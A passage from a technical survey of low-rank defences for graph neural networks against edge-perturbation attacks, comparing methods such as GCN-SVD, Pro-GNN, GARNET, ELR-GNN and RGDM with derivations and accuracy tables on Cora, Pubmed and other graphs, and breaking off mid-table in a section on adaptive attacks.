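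For a graph made entirely of separate groups of $K$ nodes, the same general bound is $\min\{nK,\ n^2/K\}$, so sparsity is more useful than low rank when $K$ is below $\sqrt n$ and less useful when $K$ is above it.

The limit concerns orders of magnitude, so combining norms can still reduce the number of measurements by a constant factor. In simulations with 40 × 40 matrices of rank 1, the combination always needed the fewest measurements, but still at least half as many as the better single norm.

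Purifying a graph is a different problem, because the defender sees every entry of the matrix, but some are wrong. The limit still largely applies when the errors are random noise. *Tight convex relaxations for sparse matrix factorization* (Richard, Obozinski and Vert, 2014) explains that a geometric quantity called the statistical dimension measures how well a penalty works both for recovery from random measurements and for denoising. By this measure, the paper's new norm for sparse, low-rank matrices performs better than any weighted sum of the two usual norms, but no fast algorithm is known for computing it exactly.

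Earlier denoising experiments also point to modest gains. In their 2012 paper on the combined penalty, Richard and colleagues corrupted 10% of the entries in a table of protein interactions. At the two lower noise levels, combining the two norms gave an error about 17% smaller than using the better one alone, but at the highest level it made no difference. Their theoretical error bound for the combination falls between the bounds for the two norms.

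The limit removes one reason to expect the two penalties to work much better together than either does alone. It does not prove that Pro-GNN's sparsity term is useless, because attackers do not place edges at random.

### Use in defences for graph neural networks

Few GNN defences, if any, appear to use the additive split directly. ELR-GNN, the method in *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks*, learns a single matrix, as Pro-GNN does, and makes it sparse by deleting weak links.

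The results above suggest that ordinary robust principal component analysis would be a poor choice for sparse citation graphs. Chen and colleagues' weighted programme is a better starting point, but it produces a clustering, which a defender would still have to turn into a graph. The obvious way is to delete every received edge that joins two clusters, but this would also delete the true edges between them.

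## Are real graphs low-rank, and what does truncation throw away?

Low-rank defences assume that a clean graph loses little when truncation removes its trailing components. Researchers use "low-rank" for at least three measures, and a graph can score low on one and high on the others.

The exact rank counts the non-zero singular values. A second measure is the number of components that together hold a chosen share, such as 90%, of the sum of squared entries. The third is an effective rank, which compares the singular values with one another. The simplest version is the stable rank,

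$$\mathrm{srank}(A)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}=\frac{2m}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The second equality holds for the adjacency matrix of a graph with $m$ edges, whose squared entries add up to $2m$.

In a graph made up of a star (one hub linked to 100 other nodes) and 1,000 separate pairs of linked nodes, the star has two singular values of 10 and each pair has two of 1. The exact rank is 2,002, and capturing 90% of the sum of squared entries takes 1,782 components, but the stable rank is only 22. Truncation to rank 2 would keep the star and erase every pair, as it did the isolated pair in the earlier example.

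A low stable rank therefore doesn't mean that a few components contain most of the graph. The stable rank even limits their share. Since no singular value exceeds $\sigma_1$, the top $r$ components hold at most $r/\mathrm{srank}(A)$ of the sum of squared entries.

*The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) provides the broadest evidence for low rank, from 679 real networks that include brain, social and ecological ones. The singular values typically fell quickly, and the stable rank was generally below 10% of the number of nodes, but the exact rank was often close to the number of nodes. In a graph the size of Cora's largest component (2,485 nodes), a stable rank of 10% would be about 248, so 50 singular components could hold at most a fifth of the sum of the squared entries.

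Thibeault and colleagues wanted to predict the large-scale behaviour of a system, such as the course of an epidemic, from a few equations. For a linear system, their error bound depends on the largest singular value that the approximation drops. A defender who wants to classify every node also has to consider the thousands of smaller values, which may describe most nodes' links. Thibeault and colleagues warn that effective ranks are often a non-negligible fraction of the network's size, and that assuming low rank without checking can oversimplify a system.

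### How much of a citation graph survives

Cora is far from low-rank when rank is computed exactly. In their survey of graph attacks, Jin and colleagues report a rank of 2,278 for Cora after Metattack has changed 10% of the edges and 2,300 after 15%, an increase of only 1%. *GARNET* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a competing defence, puts the rank of the clean graph two orders of magnitude above the 50 components that low-rank defences typically keep. That is a loose description, since the rank cannot exceed 2,485, about 50 times the number kept, but the gap is still very large.

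Exact rank counts even tiny singular values, so the share of the matrix's sum of squared entries that truncation keeps is more informative. *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks* (Chanpuriya, Tsourakakis and colleagues, 2020) reports the error of truncated SVD on eleven networks, six of which appear here. The relative error is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the original and truncated matrices, divided by the norm of the original.

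| Graph | Mean degree | Components kept | Relative error | Squared entries kept (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2.7 | 16 | 0.94 | 12% |
| Cora | 3.9 | 16 | 0.93 | 14% |
| Pubmed | 4.5 | 48 | 0.95 | 10% |
| ca-HepPh (physics co-authors) | 21.0 | 32 | 0.63 | 60% |
| Facebook | 43.7 | 32 | 0.66 | 56% |
| BlogCatalog (bloggers' friendships) | 64.8 | 128 | 0.71 | 50% |

The last column is calculated from the error, because the kept share and the squared relative error of a truncated SVD add up to 1. It is an upper limit because Chanpuriya and colleagues clipped the entries to the range from 0 to 1 before measuring the error, which can only reduce it. The three citation graphs, on which researchers usually test these defences, fit the low-rank assumption much worse than the three denser networks.

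The kept share is also the average weight that truncation leaves on a true edge. The difference $A-A_r$ is perpendicular to $A_r$, so

$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(A_r)_{ij}=\sum_{i,j}(A_r)_{ij}^2.$$

Since $A$ is 1 at edges and 0 elsewhere, the left side adds up the weights that $A_r$ gives to the graph's edges. Dividing both sides by $2m$ shows that the average of these weights equals the kept share.

At rank 16 on Cora, a true edge therefore keeps an average weight of at most 0.14. By the leverage formula, a false edge between two average nodes keeps roughly 0.01. Truncation may thus leave about ten times as much weight on a true edge as on a random false one, but it removes most of the weight of both. Edges at high-leverage nodes keep much more than the rest.

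### Accuracy and the number of components

If truncation discards useful edges, keeping more components (a higher rank $r$) should improve accuracy on a clean graph. Deng and colleagues found that GCN-SVD's clean accuracy on Cora rose considerably with $r$. At $r=50$ it scored 73.9%, while an undefended GCN scored 81.4%. When Metattack changed 10% of the edges, both scored about 69.5%. At 20%, GCN-SVD scored 62.4% and the undefended GCN 56.3%. At this rank, the defence improves accuracy only if the attacker changes more than about a tenth of the edges.

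Estimates of how much accuracy GCN-SVD loses on clean graphs vary widely. *DefenseVGAE* (2020) and *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also compared GCN-SVD with an undefended GCN. Each cell below gives the GCN's accuracy and then GCN-SVD's, in per cent.

| Study | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DefenseVGAE* | 80.4 → 64.2 | 68.1 → 59.4 | – | 95.7 → 93.9 |
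| Deng and colleagues | 81.4 → 73.9 | – | 87.2 → 84.5 | – |
| Fang and colleagues | 83.4 → 74.0 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 86.0 → 84.0 | – |
| Pro-GNN experiments | 83.5 → 80.6 | – | – | – |

The loss on Cora ranges from 3 to 16 points. The choice of rank probably explains much of this variation, because the Pro-GNN experiments allowed ranks of up to 200. *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) also reports 80.6% for GCN-SVD on clean Cora, but it probably reused the scores from the Pro-GNN experiments, since the two sets match to the decimal at 0%, 5% and 10% of edges changed. Polblogs, which suits low-rank methods unusually well, loses only about two points.

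The accuracy lost to truncation also depends on the GNN. Deng and colleagues repeated the Cora test with GPRGNN, a network that learns how much weight to give to a node's own features and to neighbours at each distance. Truncation to 50 components lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points on the clean graph and raised it by 4.2 points when Metattack changed 20% of the edges. A GCN cannot adjust its averaging in this way, which may be why it loses more accuracy from the missing edges, as it did in the earlier comparison with GraphSAGE.

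### Can a few dimensions describe a network?

Researchers have disputed since 2020 whether any low-dimensional model can reproduce a real network. That year, Seshadhri, Stolman and colleagues argued in *The impossibility of low rank representations for triangle-rich complex networks* that none can. Real networks tend to have few edges per node but many triangles, sets of three nodes that all link to each other. Seshadhri and colleagues studied a model that gives each node $i$ a vector $v_i$ and links each pair of nodes $i$ and $j$ independently with probability $v_i\cdot v_j$, clipped to between 0 and 1. They proved that if, in a network of $n$ nodes, those with an expected degree of at most $c$ form at least $\Delta n$ triangles among themselves, the number of dimensions must grow almost in proportion to $n$.

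The reasoning is simplest when all vectors have the same length $L$. No link is then more likely than $L^2$, so the expected number of triangles is at most about $L^2c^2n$. To reach $\Delta n$ triangles, $L^2$ must be at least $\Delta/c^2$, so the vectors cannot be very short. But nodes have few links, so most pairs of vectors must have small dot products, and long vectors can only avoid each other in many dimensions. A standard inequality makes this precise. If $M$ is the matrix of dot products,

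$$\mathrm{rank}(M)\ \ge\ \frac{\left(\sum_i M_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2}\ \ge\ \frac{n^2L^4}{cn(1+L^4)}\ \ge\ \frac{n}{c}\cdot\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+c^4}.$$

The bound matters only for very large graphs. With 2,500 nodes, $c=5$ and $\Delta=1$, it requires a rank of at least 0.8, which any nonzero matrix satisfies. The theorem also concerns matrices of dot products $v_i\cdot v_j$, which have no negative eigenvalues, so it does not quite cover truncated SVD, which can keep them.

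Seshadhri and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to defences because they used truncated SVD on four real networks, including a citation graph. They kept 100 components, treated the clipped entries as link probabilities and generated random graphs from them. These graphs had about the right degrees and total number of triangles, but two to three orders of magnitude too few triangles among low-degree nodes. On a Facebook network of about 4,000 nodes, even 2,000 components produced too few of these triangles.

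This test overstates the loss for a GNN. A triangle needs three links, so if truncation reduces each weight to 0.1, only one triangle in a thousand survives the random draw. A GCN multiplies a neighbour's features by the weight of a single edge in each layer, so the neighbour's contribution to that layer would shrink tenfold.

In their reply, Chanpuriya and colleagues dropped the assumption that each node has a single vector. They gave each node two, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and replaced $v_i\cdot v_j$ with $x_i\cdot y_j$, again clipped to between 0 and 1. With one vector per node, the negative dot products cannot add up to more than the positive ones. A second vector removes this limit, and clipping turns all the negative products into zeros.

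For example, a model of this kind needs only three dimensions to reproduce any number of separate, fully linked groups. It can place the groups far apart on a line, with the members of each group close together, and set the entry for two nodes to 2 minus their squared distance. Entries within a group are then close to 2 and are clipped to 1, while those between groups are negative and are clipped to 0. Before clipping, the matrix has rank at most 3, but the clipped matrix, which describes the graph, has one large singular value for every group.

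With this model, Chanpuriya and colleagues reproduced Cora and Citeseer exactly in 16 dimensions and Pubmed in 48. Truncated SVD with the same numbers of components kept at most 14% of the squared entries. The two sides agree about unclipped approximations, since Chanpuriya and colleagues themselves describe the adjacency matrix of many small groups as "very far from low-rank".

The reply does not apply to GCN-SVD, which never clips its matrix. Pro-GNN does clip, but it applies the nuclear norm to the clipped matrix, so it cannot benefit when only the unclipped matrix is low-rank.

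A defender does not want to reproduce the graph exactly, because that would preserve the attacker's changes. Chanpuriya and colleagues proved that $2c+1$ dimensions are enough to represent any graph with a maximum degree of $c$ exactly, including one that has been attacked. On the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, random graphs with the same expected degrees needed no more dimensions than the real ones, to the nearest multiple of 16. The low dimension of these citation graphs may therefore mainly reflect how few edges their nodes have. The Facebook network, by contrast, needed 32 dimensions, while its random counterparts needed 96. Classifying nodes from the exact representations also gave poor results in initial tests.

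*On the Power of Edge Independent Graph Models* (2021) notes that the two-vector model gets its triangles by memorising a single graph. A purifier that memorised its input would also keep the attacker's edges. The paper proves that any model that draws edges independently and produces varied graphs must have few triangles, whatever its rank. *On the Role of Edge Dependency in Graph Generative Models* (2023) extends this result, showing that models whose edges depend on one another can produce varied graphs with more triangles.

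### Graphs that link different classes

Low rank does not require homophily. If two groups of five nodes link only to each other, and every node links to all five in the opposite group, the eigenvalues are 5, −5 and zeros. Truncated SVD to rank 2 would reproduce this graph perfectly. Real heterophilic graphs fare much worse. Deng and colleagues tested Chameleon and Squirrel with GPRGNN, using Metattack to change 20% of the edges. The accuracies in per cent were:

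| Defence | Chameleon, clean | Chameleon, attacked | Squirrel, clean | Squirrel, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 53.2 | 39.5 | 35.2 |
| Truncated SVD | 47.3 | 45.1 | 31.4 | 23.9 |
| Pro-GNN | 48.4 | 46.7 | 31.6 | 29.4 |

Both defences left the network less accurate under attack than it was with no defence. On Chameleon, the attack lowered accuracy by about two points with the defences instead of eight without them, but the defences had already lowered accuracy on the clean graph by 13 or 14 points. On Squirrel, the attack lowered accuracy more with truncated SVD than with no defence. Under Nettack, the undefended network was again more accurate than either defence on both graphs, although this time truncated SVD did better than Pro-GNN.

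Deng and colleagues blame Pro-GNN's result on its assumption that linked nodes have similar features. This is plausible because Pro-GNN's feature-smoothness term weakens links between dissimilar nodes, and those links are common in a heterophilic graph. A run without that term would show how much of the loss comes from the low-rank penalty instead.

For truncated SVD, they say that negative edge weights prevent GPRGNN from adapting to heterophilic graphs. This can be only part of the explanation, because truncation also lowered the accuracy of H2GCN, another network designed for such graphs, by 7 to 23 points on the clean graphs. Under attack, truncation improved H2GCN's accuracy by one to two points in three of four tests, but these gains are within the variation between runs. The large losses in two networks that process the graph differently suggest that truncation removes information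 they need.

### Who loses most

Truncation should harm sparsely connected nodes most, because the leading components mainly capture large, dense patterns. Seshadhri and colleagues found triangles missing among low-degree nodes, which fits this prediction, but they measured the graph rather than a classifier's accuracy.

Fang and colleagues compared the accuracy of GCN-SVD and an undefended GCN on clean graphs, both for all test nodes and for those with at most five edges. Truncation lowered accuracy on Cora by 9.4 points overall and 9.1 points for the low-degree nodes. The losses were 1.4 and 1.8 points on Citeseer, and 2.0 and 1.5 on Pubmed. Truncation therefore did not clearly hurt low-degree nodes more than test nodes overall.

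The comparison is rather crude because low-degree nodes make up most of these graphs, so they dominate the overall figure. If low-degree nodes were 80% of the test nodes, the better-connected nodes would have lost about 10.5 points on Cora and 4 on Pubmed, and gained slightly on Citeseer. These estimates are rough because the accuracies vary by up to about 0.8 points between runs, but they give little support to the prediction.

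Under Metattack with 25% of the edges changed, truncation helped low-degree nodes about as much as others. On Cora, it raised accuracy by 19 points overall and by 20 for low-degree nodes. Fang and colleagues stress that GCN-SVD remains less accurate on low-degree nodes than on others. But they found the same pattern in an undefended GCN on clean graphs, so truncation need not be the cause.

The GCN's self-loops may be what protects low-degree nodes that lose many of their true edges. The standard datasets also exclude many of the nodes most at risk. Fang and colleagues followed the usual practice of keeping only the largest connected component. On Citeseer this removes more than 1,200 of 3,327 nodes, including every isolated pair and small disconnected group of nodes.

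## Can a low-rank defence keep more of the graph and run on large ones?

A defender can preserve more of the graph by keeping more components, but each one adds computation to the decomposition. The truncated graph is also dense, and Pro-GNN repeats the decomposition throughout training. Deng and colleagues ran into these limits on Pubmed, which has only about 20,000 nodes. Both truncated SVD and Pro-GNN ran out of memory when the network was GPRGNN. Both ran with a GCN, but ten runs of Pro-GNN would have taken an estimated 30 days, so Deng and colleagues replaced Pro-GNN's full SVD with a truncated one. For ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers, one dense matrix in single precision would take up about 115 gigabytes.

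For GCN-SVD, the memory problem is avoidable. A GCN uses the truncated matrix $A_r$ only to multiply a matrix $H$ of node features, and

$$A_r H = U_r\big(\Sigma_r (V_r^{\top} H)\big).$$

Multiplying from the inside out requires only the thin matrices $U_r$ and $V_r$. At $r=50$ on Pubmed, each has about one million entries, while $A_r$ has 389 million. Multiplying $A_r$ by a column of ones in the same way gives the degrees for the normalisation. This saves memory but does not restore the edges that truncation removed.

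### How GARNET builds a sparse graph

GARNET, the defence that Deng and colleagues propose, also computes just a few leading components. It treats them as a map of the nodes and builds a new graph from the map:

1. Compute the $r$ smallest eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_r$ of the received graph's normalised Laplacian, $I-D^{-1/2}A'D^{-1/2}$, and their vectors $v_1,\dots,v_r$.
2. Give each node a position in $r$ dimensions, which is its row in the matrix $V=\big[\sqrt{|1-\lambda_1|}\,v_1,\ \dots,\ \sqrt{|1-\lambda_r|}\,v_r\big]$. This is the weighted spectral embedding.
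3. Link each node to the $k$ nodes nearest to it.
4. Prune the links that fit the embedding badly.
5. Train any GNN on the result.

The normalised adjacency matrix has eigenvalues $1-\lambda_i$. If its $r$ eigenvalues with the largest absolute values are all non-negative, $VV^{\top}$ equals its truncated SVD. GARNET therefore starts from much the same information as GCN-SVD.

The earlier toy graph of two groups of five, with its false edge between $a$ and $b$, shows the difference. Without self-loops and with $r=2$, node $a$ lies 0.07 from the members of its own group, 0.50 from $b$ and 0.57 from the rest of $b$'s group. If $k=4$, every node links only to its own group, which restores the clean graph exactly. If $k=5$, every node must also link to one node in the other group, and $a$ links to $b$. Pruning all links longer than 0.2 would then remove the false edge.

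The recovered graph has rank 10, the maximum, although the positions have only two dimensions. Truncated SVD limits the rank of the adjacency matrix, while GARNET limits only the number of dimensions in the map. Applying a distance cut-off to positions with few dimensions can produce a high-rank graph, as in the earlier example of groups placed along a line.

On Cora, the rank of GARNET's graph is close to that of the clean graph. This is weak evidence of recovery, since many unrelated sparse graphs also have high rank. Deng and colleagues checked recovery more directly on five random nodes after Metattack had changed 20% of the edges. Of the nodes within two edges of each of the five in the clean graph, 94% were also within two edges in GARNET's graph. But only 65% of the nodes within two edges in GARNET's graph were that close in the clean graph, so GARNET also adds many new connections.

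### Why true edges should be short

Deng and colleagues justify the nearest-neighbour step with a theorem that the squared lengths of a graph's edges in its own embedding add up to at most $0.25r$, provided $\lambda_r\le 1$. The theorem is false as stated, because the sum is 2 for a star with nine outer nodes and $r=1$. The proof uses an identity that holds only after dividing each node's position by the square root of its degree, and the bound is valid with that correction.

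The idea behind it is sound. If every node has the same degree, the average squared distance between linked nodes along component $i$ is $\lambda_i$ times the average for random pairs (except for the first component, which is constant). Linked nodes are therefore much closer than random ones along components with small $\lambda_i$.

However, the corrected bound applies to any graph, including an attacked one, so it also limits the lengths of false edges. To separate false edges from true ones, GARNET needs the original low-rank assumption that an attack barely changes the leading components. If it holds, the embedding of the attacked graph resembles that of the clean graph, in which a false edge between two communities is long. An attacker who disturbs the leading components removes this protection, although GARNET withstood one such attack better than the older low-rank defences.

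GARNET's choice of components can also discard useful structure. In the earlier graph, where two groups of five link only to each other, the normalised eigenvalues are 1, −1 and zeros. GARNET would keep 1 and then the zeros, which puts all ten nodes at the same point, while truncated SVD would reproduce the graph exactly. Real heterophilic graphs are less extreme, and GARNET did much better than truncated SVD on Chameleon and Squirrel.

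### Pruning and cost

The pruning rule comes from a statistical model that treats the columns of $V$ as random draws from a Gaussian distribution. The graph's Laplacian serves as the inverse of the covariance matrix, and the best graph is the one that makes the observed columns most likely. Searching over all pairs of nodes would take at least $n^2$ operations per step, so GARNET considers only the links in the nearest-neighbour graph. It scores each link by its spectral embedding distortion,

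$$s_{ij}=\frac{\|U_i-U_j\|^2}{\|V_i-V_j\|^2},$$

where $U$ is a similar embedding of the nearest-neighbour graph. Links with low scores go. A high score means that two nodes are close in the received graph's embedding but far apart in the new graph, so the link between them adds something that the other links do not.

The published code computes only the denominator and deletes links above a chosen length. Deng and colleagues argue that the numerator varies little from link to link in such a dense neighbour graph, and they found that omitting it did not reduce accuracy. Pruning adds about two points of accuracy over the nearest-neighbour graph alone.

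For a graph with $m$ edges, the purification takes on the order of

$$r(m+kn)+n\log n$$

operations, which is nearly proportional to the size of the graph. Deng and colleagues set $r$ to about ten times the number of classes, which gives 50 on the small graphs and 500 on the large ones, and $k$ to between 30 and 50.

### GARNET's results

The table gives accuracies in per cent. Metattack changed 20% of the edges, and Nettack made five changes per target.

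| Network, graph and attack | No defence | Truncated SVD | Pro-GNN | GARNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora, clean | 81.4 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| GCN, Cora, Metattack | 56.3 | 62.4 | 72.3 | 73.9 |
| GCN, Cora, Nettack | 55.7 | 60.3 | 65.4 | 67.0 |
| GCN, Pubmed, Metattack | 77.2 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| GCN, Pubmed, Nettack | 66.7 | 79.6 | 71.9 | 86.1 |
| GPRGNN, Cora, Metattack | 74.3 | 78.5 | 76.3 | 81.3 |
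| GPRGNN, Pubmed, Metattack | 84.2 | out of memory | out of memory | 85.7 |

GARNET keeps more of the graph information the GCN needs than truncated SVD does. On clean Cora, it lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with 7.5 for truncated SVD. Under Metattack on Cora, GARNET leads Pro-GNN by only 1.6 points, about as much as the results vary between runs, and the two are level when the attack changes 10% of the edges. The choice of network matters just as much, since GPRGNN without a defence scores slightly higher on attacked Cora than a GCN with GARNET.

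These tests do not include a classifier that ignores the graph. In the Pro-GNN experiments, which used the same node split, such a classifier scored 62.1% on Cora and 84.1% on Pubmed. GARNET scores far higher on Cora but only one point higher on Pubmed under Metattack.

The strongest evidence for GARNET comes from large graphs. Deng and colleagues used GR-BCD, an attack related to PRBCD that needs less memory, on ogbn-arxiv and on ogbn-products, a network of 2.4 million products. They compared GARNET with defences that could handle graphs of this size, including GNNGuard, which favours links between similar nodes.

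| Defence | ogbn-arxiv: clean | 25% changed | 50% changed | ogbn-products: clean | 25% changed | 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 70.7 | 45.2 | 39.1 | 75.7 | 64.7 | 62.7 |
| GNNGuard | 68.8 | 47.5 | 41.2 | 74.8 | 66.8 | 63.2 |
| GARNET | 69.9 | 61.3 | 60.9 | 76.1 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

Doubling the attack barely affects GARNET, as expected if most of the changes miss the leading 500 components. The whole process took 40 minutes on ogbn-arxiv and four hours on ogbn-products, about a third of GNNGuard's time. A graph-free baseline would show how much of the 60.9% on ogbn-arxiv comes from the purified graph.

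### Learning a thin matrix instead of a full one

ELR-GNN, the method in *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks*, stays closer to Pro-GNN but replaces the full matrix with a product of thin ones. The first stage is a coarse estimate, for which a truncated SVD supplies the $d$ largest singular values $S_d$ and their vectors $U_d$. The estimate of the graph is

$$A_d=\Lambda\Lambda^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=U_dS_d^{1/2}.$$

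In the second stage, ELR-GNN sets every entry of $A_d$ below a threshold to zero, normalises the result and gives it to a GCN. Training alternates between updating the GCN's weights and updating $U_d$, while $S_d$ stays fixed. The updates to $U_d$ reduce the classification error, the squared distance between the learned graph and the received one, and the penalty $\|\Lambda\|_F^2$.

That penalty is the nuclear norm of $\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so its nuclear norm is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals $\|\Lambda\|_F^2$. Before thresholding, ELR-GNN therefore penalises the same quantity as Pro-GNN, but it needs only one decomposition.

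The paper compares the three low-rank defences under Metattack with 25% of the edges changed:

| Dataset | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN | ELR-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 49.7%, 65 seconds | 69.7%, 18.6 hours | 76.7%, 119 seconds |
| Citeseer | 64.8%, 62 seconds | 68.9%, 12.2 hours | 73.2%, 89 seconds |
| Polblogs | 52.0%, 22 seconds | 63.1%, 2.1 hours | 76.7%, 52 seconds |

ELR-GNN is about 150 to 560 times as fast as Pro-GNN and more accurate at this level of attack. On Citeseer it is more accurate at every level of attack, but on Cora it is less accurate when 5% of the edges are changed or the graph is clean. On clean Cora it scores 80.7%, against 82.9% for Pro-GNN and 83.5% for an undefended GCN. On Polblogs, Pro-GNN without feature smoothness is more accurate than ELR-GNN when the attack changes 10% to 20% of the edges. Pro-GNN's accuracies come from its original experiments, and later studies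 failed to reproduce its strong results, so if anything the comparison favours Pro-GNN.

In an ablation on Polblogs at 25%, starting from random vectors instead of the SVD lowers accuracy from 76.7% to 50.2%, and dropping the closeness term lowers it to 52.2%. Removing the $\|\Lambda\|_F^2$ penalty lowers it to 67.1%, although the results for that version vary by about six points between runs. Removing the threshold lowers accuracy by less than one point, so sparsity contributes little to accuracy here.

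ELR-GNN keeps the leading singular values fixed but lets training correct the vectors. However, its starting estimate is flawed. The paper states that the left and right singular vectors of a symmetric matrix are the same, but they have opposite signs when the eigenvalue is negative. The formula $\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$ therefore makes negative eigenvalues positive. For a star with $k$ outer nodes and $d=2$, it gives the hub a self-loop of weight $\sqrt{k}$, links the outer nodes to one another with weight $1/\sqrt{k}$ and erases every true edge. This may do little harm in a homophilic graph, since nodes that share a neighbour often share a class.

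It is also unclear whether ELR-GNN would run on large graphs. Applying the threshold as the paper describes requires first computing all $n^2$ entries of $A_d$, and the largest graph in the experiments has 2,485 nodes.

### Other ways to use the low-rank assumption

One defence, LRGNN, does use the additive split from robust principal component analysis. *Speedup Robust Graph Structure Learning with Low-Rank Information* (2021) describes how it separates the received matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part, then minimises the rank of the first while suppressing the second. A variant saves memory by storing sparse matrices. The paper reports robustness comparable to the best methods of the time with much less computation, especially on large graphs. LRGNN still assumes that a clean graph is low-rank, and also assumes that the attack is sparse, so it has the difficulty described earlier,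 that the true edges of a sparse citation graph fit the sparse part as well as the false ones do.

PTDNet, also from 2021, trains a small neural network to decide which edges of the input graph to keep. It adds the nuclear norm of the filtered graph to the training loss, which favours low rank without replacing the graph with its leading components. The graph stays sparse because PTDNet can only delete edges.

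A third approach changes what the cleaned graph should resemble. In *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) keep Pro-GNN's nuclear and $\ell_1$ norms but pull the learned graph towards the normalised adjacency matrix and its second and third powers, which describe paths of two and three steps. They argue that a few false edges change only a small fraction of these paths.

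Raising a matrix to a power also acts as a mild truncation, because it shrinks small eigenvalues proportionally more than large ones. The toy graph's normalised eigenvalues with self-loops are 1, 0.94, −0.14 and 0.13, and their cubes are 1, 0.83, −0.003 and 0.002. The method therefore relies on the leading components even more than Pro-GNN does. When Metattack changed 25% of the edges, the method scored 71.5% on Cora and 83.0% on Polblogs, compared with 69.7% and 63.2% for Pro-GNN. When it changed 20%, the two were level on Cora. Yang and colleagues found that the most useful target was the original matrix under light attack and its powers under heavy attack. The algorithm still lowers the singular values in every pass, so it is no faster than Pro-GNN.

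In *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) train the network to classify correctly despite small errors in the leading components. They compute a low-rank approximation of the normalised matrix once, with 30 components on small graphs and 150 on Pubmed. At each training step, they shift the eigenvectors, and separately the eigenvalues, a short distance in the direction that most increases the classification error. They report better robustness in three GNNs without a loss of accuracy. The method still discards the trailing components.

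### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has changed how defenders choose the rank and what they make low-rank. *GADPN* (Deng and Liu, 2026) addresses the choice of rank by treating accuracy on the validation nodes as an unknown function of the rank. It tests a few values and uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which to try next. A randomised SVD, which compresses the matrix before decomposing it, reduces the computation. GADPN then removes a small random share of the edges and uses the resulting shifts in the singular values to refine the graph. It still assumes that small singular values are mostly noise, but sets the cutoff from the data. It is designed for ordinary noise rather than attacks.

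*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) moves the low-rank penalty away from the graph. Two 2025 defences it cites, one built on ensembles and one on tensors, still reduce the rank of the adjacency matrix. RGDM keeps the attacked graph as it is and adds synthetic labelled nodes with links to the real ones. An autoencoder first learns to compress each node and its links into a short list of numbers, the latent features, while a filter drops suspicious edges from its training. A diffusion model then generates new lists for each class, and the autoencoder decodes them into nodes and links.

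If the rows of $Z$ hold the latent features, the penalty is the sum of all but the $r_0$ largest eigenvalues of $ZZ^{\top}$. Unlike the nuclear norm, it does not penalise the leading directions. It also takes little compute, because $Z$ has few columns. The method still assumes that useful information lies in the leading directions, but these are now directions of learned features. Wang and colleagues found that the leading directions of the latent features they examined contained more information about the classes than about the attack.

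They also tested the two kinds of penalty inside the same system, with a GCN as the classifier and 25% of the edges changed by Metattack:

| Low-rank penalty | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 60.4 | 54.9 | 80.9 |
| On the adjacency matrix | 61.0 | 60.3 | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| On the latent features | 61.4 | 62.8 | 56.5 | 81.5 |

Making the adjacency matrix low-rank adds one point of accuracy on Cora and nothing useful elsewhere. The latent penalty adds 0.7 to 2.5 points. Training the autoencoder to ignore suspicious edges matters more, since removing that part lowers accuracy by three to five points. Even the complete system with a GCN is less accurate than the graph-free baseline from the Pro-GNN experiments on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, probably because the false edges are still in the graph.

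RGDM is more useful as an addition to a strong defence. SG-GSR, a 2024 method that refines the graph itself, scored 77.8% on Cora under the same attack, and adding RGDM raised this to 79.1%. The other three datasets gained between 1.0 and 2.6 points. Training the autoencoder took about 2.5 hours on Pubmed and 7.5 hours on ogbn-arxiv, using one A100 graphics card.

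## What happens when the attacker knows about the defence?

Most of the attacks in the tests so far were designed against an undefended GCN. An attacker who knows that the defender will replace the graph with a low-rank approximation can choose different edges to change. Entezari and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced GCN-SVD, using an attack they called LowBlow.

### LowBlow

LowBlow starts from $\delta A$, the matrix of changes that Nettack makes. It computes the SVD of $\delta A$, replaces some of its leading components with the corresponding components of the clean matrix $A$, and adds the result to $A$. It treats the feature matrix the same way. The aim is to move the disturbance into the components that truncation keeps.

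Nettack's edge changes at a single node have rank 2, so every component of $\delta A$ after the second is zero. Inserting components of $A$ into $\delta A$ therefore adds a second copy of those components to $A$, which doubles their singular values. If the replaced range includes the first two positions, none of Nettack's edge changes remain. Whether or not it does, most entries of the matrix can change by a fraction, which no attacker could achieve by adding and deleting links. Mujkanovic and colleagues object to LowBlow for this reason.

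The table gives the share of targets classified correctly:

| Model and attack | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, LowBlow | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| GCN-SVD, Nettack | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| GCN-SVD, LowBlow | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| t-PINE, Nettack | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| t-PINE, LowBlow | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

GCN-SVD's accuracy is 40% to 50% lower under LowBlow than under Nettack. Truncating the inputs of t-PINE, the tensor method, reduced its accuracy under LowBlow to 0.29 and 0.27 on the two citation graphs.

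Deng and colleagues later built a version of LowBlow on top of Metattack and used it to test GARNET. They ran it on Cora with a 20% budget and GPRGNN as the network. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Defence | Metattack | LowBlow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 74.8 |
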